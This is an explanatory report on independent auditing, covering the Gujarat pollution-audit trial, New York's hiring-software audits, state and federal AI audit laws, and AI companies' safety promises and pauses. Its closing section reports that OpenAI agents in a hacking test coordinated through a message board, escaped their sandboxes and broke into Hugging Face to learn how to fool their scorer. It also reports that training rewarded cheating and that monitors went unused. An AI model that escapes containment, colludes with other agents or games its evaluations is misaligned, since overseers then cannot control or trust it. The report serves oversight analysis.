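METR refuses payment for its reviews, but it still needs a company's permission to see anything confidential. Auditors in most other industries depend even more on the companies they check, because those companies hire and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of what happens when this arrangement changes, run on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Because factories were assigned to the new audit rules at random, differences between the two groups should come from the rules and not from which factories volunteer for a strict audit.

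### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to get a yearly outside audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid on average only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

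The researchers checked the auditors' reports by sending engineers from technical colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Auditors also overstated the pollution of some very clean factories, perhaps because making up a typical reading is cheaper than taking a real one.

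### The same auditors under different rules

The trial covered 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers moved 233 of them to a new system and kept the other 240 on the existing one. Each factory in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, whom it had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. Engineers also made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

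Repeating a fifth of the readings is enough to make cheating risky for an auditor who does many audits. If each visit has a 20 per cent chance of a repeat check, an auditor who fakes the results of ten visits has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them checked.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but auditors' readings for airborne particles still clustered below the limit more than the engineers' did.

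Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. This is a problem for audit schemes that rely on choosing auditors with good reputations.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system got them at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody rechecks can take a bribe even if assigned at random. Rechecks alone would also be weak, because an auditor whom factories can choose still profits from a reputation for leniency.

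### What honest reports did to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories from both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.40. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this modest effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

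Water pollution accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* summarises the result as a 28 per cent reduction in air and water pollutants, a stronger claim than the journal article supports. J-PAL is a research network to which the trial's authors belong.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The improvement came from the worst polluters, because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with over 70 per cent where a factory exceeded it tenfold.

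The researchers estimate the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The state then adopted only part of the system. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015, after the court gave its approval. Factories now pay the fees, and software picks the auditors so that officials can't influence the choice. But by 2019 the board had not introduced repeat visits, possibly because it lacked money and staff or because existing auditors had influence. The researchers' reasoning implies that this leaves room for bribes, and the trial provides no evidence that the reduced version works as well. Two other Indian states studied the scheme but did not change their own rules.

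The new system also did nothing about factories that avoided audits. About 30 per cent of the factories in each group filed no report in the first year, although the penalty could be closure. Factories that don't file usually claim that the rules don't apply to them. New York City's law on hiring software made it much easier for employers to make the same claim.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

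New York's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have the software audited every year for racial and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants that they use it. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains that the auditor must have had no part in making or using the software and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors.

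The audit calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students searched for these audits as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers between late October and early November 2023. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

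The other 95 per cent didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover software only if an employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two companies use the same program to rank applicants. One gives the ranking 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 30 per cent, while the other gives each 35 per cent. Only the first needs an audit, and outsiders can't tell which company that is.

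Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. When the researchers contacted employers to check their results, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, since not every employer uses such software. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. This makes the law nearly impossible to evaluate, because nobody knows how many audits there should be.

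Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the software.

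Such behaviour makes financial sense because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation, while a published audit that shows bias could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. An employer in New York could get an honest report and keep it to itself, whereas factories in Gujarat could get a false report from a friendly auditor.

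Most employers rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors usually see the vendor's training data or how the program works. The city could not easily fix this because it can regulate employers in New York but not software companies elsewhere.

### When someone checked the city's work

The law relies on complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found some of the department's compliance reviews inaccurate. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx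 (2025).

N'dure reports on a software vendor's website that the department surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors in effect checked the department's work, as the engineers had checked the work of Gujarat's auditors. They reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These violations were not proven, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the department was missing a great deal. N'dure also reports that three quarters of test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring software never reached the department.

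Enforcement may now improve. The department has promised to look for violations without waiting for complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) says the department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner with an interest in automated decisions. But better enforcement alone can't close the gap in the definition, because an employer that gives the score slightly less weight may be obeying the law.

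### Illinois, California and the White House

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its law, SB 315, requires each large developer to have an audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the definition of a large developer, whichever is later. California and New York State only ask such companies to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

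| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | New York City | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Employer | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Common fund, at a fixed rate | Employer | Developer, regardless of the result |
| Control of auditors | Certification by the board | Certification, repeat visits and bonuses for accuracy | Rules on independence, but no approval by the city | Rules on competence and financial ties |
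| Consequence of a bad finding | Fine, closure or loss of utilities | Fine, closure or loss of utilities | No penalty for the bias itself under this law | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, if the developer broke the law |

In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But Illinois forbids developers to make any payment depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The payment rule is useful because factories in Gujarat could make payment depend on a favourable report. However, an auditor who will need a new contract next year still has a reason to please the client, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

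The Illinois law is stronger on access. Wilson Sonsini says the developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. METR has sometimes had such access, but only because a company agreed to it. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, says the developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. An Illinois developer would therefore find it harder to hide an unfavourable audit than a New York employer would.

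It is less clear what the auditor must look for. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the developer meets its obligations under the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader audit that covers the models' risks and the measures against them. On the narrower reading, a developer could pass by following a weak safety policy. The law firm Akerman says the law leaves the public to judge whether a developer's disclosures are good enough.

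Only the attorney general can seek the fines, and private citizens can't sue under the law. A $1 million fine is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Gujarat's board could stop a factory from operating, and in the year before the trial it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories. Even so, honest audits changed behaviour only at factories that expected severe punishment. An Illinois audit will probably have more effect through publicity, lawsuits under other laws and worried customers than through the fine.

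Two Californian bills address other parts of the problem. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private organisations that certify the safety practices of AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but it would help developers defend themselves against some injury lawsuits. A developer that failed would lose this advantage but could still sell its models. If several organisations offered certificates, developers could shop around for the most lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat did.

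AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Illinois could use this check too, but it covers how auditors behave, not what happens to a company after a bad finding. Neither bill, as introduced, would assign auditors to companies or pay auditors from a common fund.

The federal government has no comparable law. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. Companies will therefore probably choose and pay their own auditors, and they face no legal penalty for ignoring a bad finding.

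### Paying auditors from a common fund

A state could adapt the Gujarat trial's approach to AI by charging every large developer a fixed fee, keeping a list of qualified auditors and assigning one to each company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, as in finance. This would make sense for AI too, because an auditor would spend much of the first year learning how the company trains and monitors its models.

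As far as Duflo and colleagues knew in 2013, audited companies hired their own auditors in every market. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States set up a body to decide who may audit public companies and to punish bad auditors, but rejected a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to accept payment upfront, so that a company couldn't withhold the fee after an unfavourable rating. These reforms reduced the auditor's dependence on the client but didn't end it.

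AI auditing has two practical difficulties that the Gujarat trial didn't have. The trial could draw on dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and some of those have worked closely with the developers. If only two or three firms qualify, random assignment may give a company much the same auditor as it would have chosen. Repeat checks would also have to be more frequent. If each report had a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an auditor with one client and one report a year would be checked only once every five years on average, so it would be better to repeat part of every audit.

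### Pollution is easier to measure than AI risk

An engineer who doubts a report on a chimney can measure the smoke again and compare the result with the legal limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for airborne particles. Two honest teams should get similar results. AI auditors have no comparable measurement or legal limit. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating that honest auditors could have reported very different figures.

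No law sets a limit on how much risk an AI model may pose. New York's hiring law is a useful comparison because it has an agreed measure, the impact ratio, but no legal limit. Even if auditors calculated the ratio correctly, the law did not require employers to improve it. Similarly, making auditors of advanced AI more independent could make their judgements more honest without giving a regulator a clear reason to act.

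The analogy works better for promises that are easy to check, such as running the biological tests listed in a company's policy before releasing a model, or having classifiers cover every route that customers and contractors use. Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether the company kept these promises, and the company has the same reason as a factory to want a friendly auditor. Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap was a fault of this kind. A regulator could use Gujarat's methods to check such promises without first settling how to measure the risk of a catastrophe.

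For harder questions, a regulator could test the auditors instead of repeating their work. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They used repeat measurements instead, which were good enough for pollution. In AI, the auditing games described earlier already use planted faults. A regulator could occasionally include a model with a deliberately hidden fault among those an auditor checks, and base part of the fee on whether the auditor finds it.

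The bonuses would have to reflect how hard the faults are to find. The sandbagging game showed that a capable team with no reason to cheat can still miss a hidden fault, so a single miss would be weak evidence about an auditor's honesty. Over many tests, though, the regulator could learn which auditors find more faults, and whether auditors look less hard when the client is paying.

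## Promises AI companies made about their own conduct

A regulator or auditor can check a promise only if everyone agrees on what would count as keeping it. OpenAI made one of the best-known promises in AI safety without settling this.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the [computing power] we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never received anything close to this, according to about six people familiar with its work.

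The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, publicly confirmed the shortage when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had come second to "shiny products". He did not give a percentage, but Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

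Whether that share broke the promise depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years with most of the total in the fourth. A share of 1 to 2 per cent would clearly fall short of 5 per cent a year, but would be acceptable if most of the computing power was to come at the end. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, a fifth of the original amount would be 2 per cent of the total by the end.

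OpenAI closed the team after ten months, well before the fourth year. It told the team's roughly 25 members after Sutskever and Leike had both announced their departures, and gave those who remained other work. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the company described this as integrating the group more deeply into its research. In reply to Leike, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman emphasised testing the models OpenAI was developing over theories about how to make future ones safe. This is a reasonable research strategy, and OpenAI followed it in its later work with Apollo Research on covert actions, but it doesn't explain why the company withheld computing power from the team while it still existed.

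The promise also depended heavily on Sutskever, who Kahn's sources said was the only person with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share. In November 2023 he voted to fire Altman, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had been a problem from the start.

Outsiders had little chance of learning about this at the time. Employees who left OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their equity if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. Fear of losing equity was one reason Kahn's sources stayed anonymous. Their anonymity makes their account harder to check, but Leike's public statement supports its main point. Goldman (2024) reports that Leike ended his posts by urging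 the remaining staff to change the company's culture themselves.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was about its own models and was much more detailed. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. A footnote added that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in Anthropic's own.

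By May 2025 Anthropic had worked out what a pause would involve. If a model needed the ASL-3 security standard before Anthropic had met it, the company would stop training any model at least as capable. In the meantime, it could use simpler protections if they gave the same assurance. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, for a security problem, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

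That month Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, including the classifiers against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them, and that it applied the stricter protections when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is good evidence that a written rule can change what a company does. But the biological classifiers did not run on the contractor platforms for the next eleven months, so Anthropic kept the promise less completely than it believed.

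Anthropic also made the security standard slightly easier to meet that month. According to its published version history, the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders of any kind. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. That may be true, but a rule constrains a company less if the company can adjust it just as it takes effect.

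In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, its commitments depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
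| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to pause in a close race if even one competitor has weak safeguards. A pause would probably be most needed in that situation, and would probably also set the company back the most.

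The new commitments may soon be tested. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. According to METR's Ajeya Cotra, Anthropic seems to have crossed this threshold. If Anthropic agrees, it will have to decide whether it has a significant lead. Anthropic makes this judgement itself, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to believe that its rivals are close behind.

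### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. It says that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, they would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in an interview quoted by Futurism.

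Anthropic gives other reasons too. Its thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for a single company.

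In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. An AI company's promise to pause is also meant to stop it from giving in to temptation later, and it loses most of its value if the company can drop it when competition increases.

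In Anthropic's defence, it had said from the beginning that the policy would change, and it published its reasons. It also made the change before it had to pause, so it did not ignore a rule that was in force. The argument about competitors could be correct, depending on how much Anthropic's research and example improve safety elsewhere and how far rivals would get during a pause, but the company gave no estimate of either. The argument about ambiguous thresholds is weaker. Anthropic already applied the stricter protections when in doubt, which was sensible, and it could have kept doing so without giving up the promise to pause.

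The new policy also includes measures that make it easier to find out what Anthropic is doing, though they don't require it to stop. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on comparing its risks with those of competitors. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, as such agreements had helped to hide OpenAI's broken promise.

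The old promise may have had more influence outside the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws now require some of the transparency, so Anthropic can't undo it by changing its policy.

### The pauses of 2026

Less than six months after Anthropic gave up its promise, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

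On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's written rule against developing a "Critical" model without stricter safeguards probably played some part in its decisions in August. The rule would explain why the company restricted work on Astra before it was certain of the model's level. But OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face incident, which seems the more important cause, since the wider pause covered models other than Astra. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

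Anthropic's pause was more limited. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The new version of its policy did not clearly require a pause, but Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The timing suggests that it paused because of the breaches.

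OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Neither account attributes the pause to a threshold in a safety policy.

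OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Because this condition depends on safeguards rather than competitors, it is closer to the promise Anthropic had dropped than to the one that replaced it. The pause only slightly weakens the claim that competition makes it unrealistic for a company to stop by itself, because a pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than one that lasts until somebody solves a difficult research problem.

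The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI made it before the public had used the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI gave up its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example here of a company accepting a setback because of its own evaluation. But Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach that month, and another incident would have been very damaging for OpenAI, so the same test result might have led to a different decision a year earlier.

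In most of these cases, the company stopped more because of an incident than because of a written rule. Such a pause can prevent another incident, but a safety policy is supposed to work before anything goes wrong.

Staff may have influenced the decisions too. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is evidence that some people who work in AI were concerned about the speed of development before their companies paused. The number of signatures gives only a minimum for how many shared this view, because people who agree with a letter may be afraid to sign it. The letter also doesn't prove that staff caused the August pauses, since the Hugging Face incident happened in the same month. The concern was not confined to junior staff, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in September titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

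### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

These cases are all famous, and companies may treat their less prominent promises differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at a whole set of promises. Fifteen companies had made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights from theft, and to research AI's risks to society.

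The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question if the documents showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (about 76 per cent). The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. OpenAI led Anthropic by a single question, and the scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so that lead means little. The gap between the top and bottom scores is more meaningful, though Apple had much less time to publish anything.

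The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only 17 matches its scores for individual companies. A zero doesn't necessarily mean poor security, since the companies had not promised to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting, and describing security measures in detail can help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that some companies did publish useful information.

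Other scores are too generous. Companies that don't make audio or images automatically got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. The average was 84 per cent among the eight companies that do make them. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to do this anyway. The study can't show whether any of them would have behaved differently without the commitments.

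A company's score can be a poor guide to the conduct people care about. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research even though it closed its Superalignment team during the period the study covers. The point was correct under the study's rules because OpenAI did publish safety research. But the study's questions did not cover whether OpenAI had given its researchers the computing power it promised them, and its public documents would not have shown this.

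### Scoring the safety policies

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, measured how much twelve companies commit to in their safety policies. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, does not check whether the companies keep those commitments. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every policy from 0 to 100 per cent on each one. Definite wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

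The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The scores depend partly on judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety policy |
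|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the policy) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The percentages in the two columns aren't comparable, because the standard for the safety policies was much more demanding. But the companies rank in a similar order in both, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Companies that promise more may also do more. But both studies relied on what the companies had written, so OpenAI and Anthropic may just write more, and more carefully, about safety than the others do.

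The type of evidence an assessment uses may affect how companies rank. A third assessment, AI Lab Watch, also covers areas such as safety research and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Meta's policy contains more explicit commitments on some points, such as working out how a catastrophe could happen, while Google DeepMind's uses more phrases like "if deemed necessary".

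Anthropic's 34 per cent, the highest score, is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the general promise to pause. Anthropic replaced that policy within a year and dropped the general promise. Anyone who used the score in 2026 to judge how Anthropic would respond to a dangerous model would be relying on an outdated policy.

SaferAI lists six companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a policy but had not done so, so they had no policy to score. They include the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

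xAI did publish a policy, and committed itself in it to sharing the results of its evaluations. It then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report such results. An earlier draft of the policy had included specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. In August xAI published the final version without those limits.

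## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had a published safety policy, used software to monitor its models and worked regularly with outside evaluators, but none of these prevented the attack. The incident is unusually well documented because on 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation.

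OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service from which agents could download software. During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving each other notes on this service, and then using it to reach the internet.

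The first warnings came more than six weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another, then reached the internet | Around 26 May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator rights over the shared service during an ExploitGym run | Received an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
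| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests |
| 8 to 10 July | Got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed | Did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Did not notice |
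| 13 to 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 and 21 July | | Connected the alert to Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym from running at all and told the public |

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

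The harm could have been greater. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests. But they had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, code and internal messaging.

### An attack that could not improve the score

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. They did not use this method because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how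 they had found the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the test never made this check. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first evening and passed.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board.

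### Safeguards that were missing or switched off

The sandboxes depended on a shared service that could reach the internet. After the takeover in early July, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used, but within about a day of the restart the agents had found another. OpenAI eventually removed the service from this research environment. That was better than fixing one weakness at a time, because agents trained to find unknown weaknesses will probably find the next one too.

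OpenAI had deliberately turned off the classifiers that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks. It says these classifiers would have flagged what the agents were doing. This is probably true, but a filter that blocks hacking would also block the hacking test. To find out how dangerous a model is, a company has to remove some of its protections, and safety then depends on containment and monitoring.

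OpenAI could have monitored the test without spoiling it. It already had software that read the chains of thought of its internal coding agents and of models in many training runs, but it did not run this software on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitors the company had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By then OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have been slower. Even so, the gap in coverage resembles the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where a good safeguard was also not running where the company needed it.

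Training had made the agents' behaviour worse. The main model in the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. During one of the training runs that produced the model, agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often.

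The message board and the internet route were also open while this model was in training, so every week that OpenAI failed to close them gave the model more chances to learn that such shortcuts worked. If the team that noticed them in May had been able to get them closed, OpenAI might have had a less dangerous model as well as a safer network.

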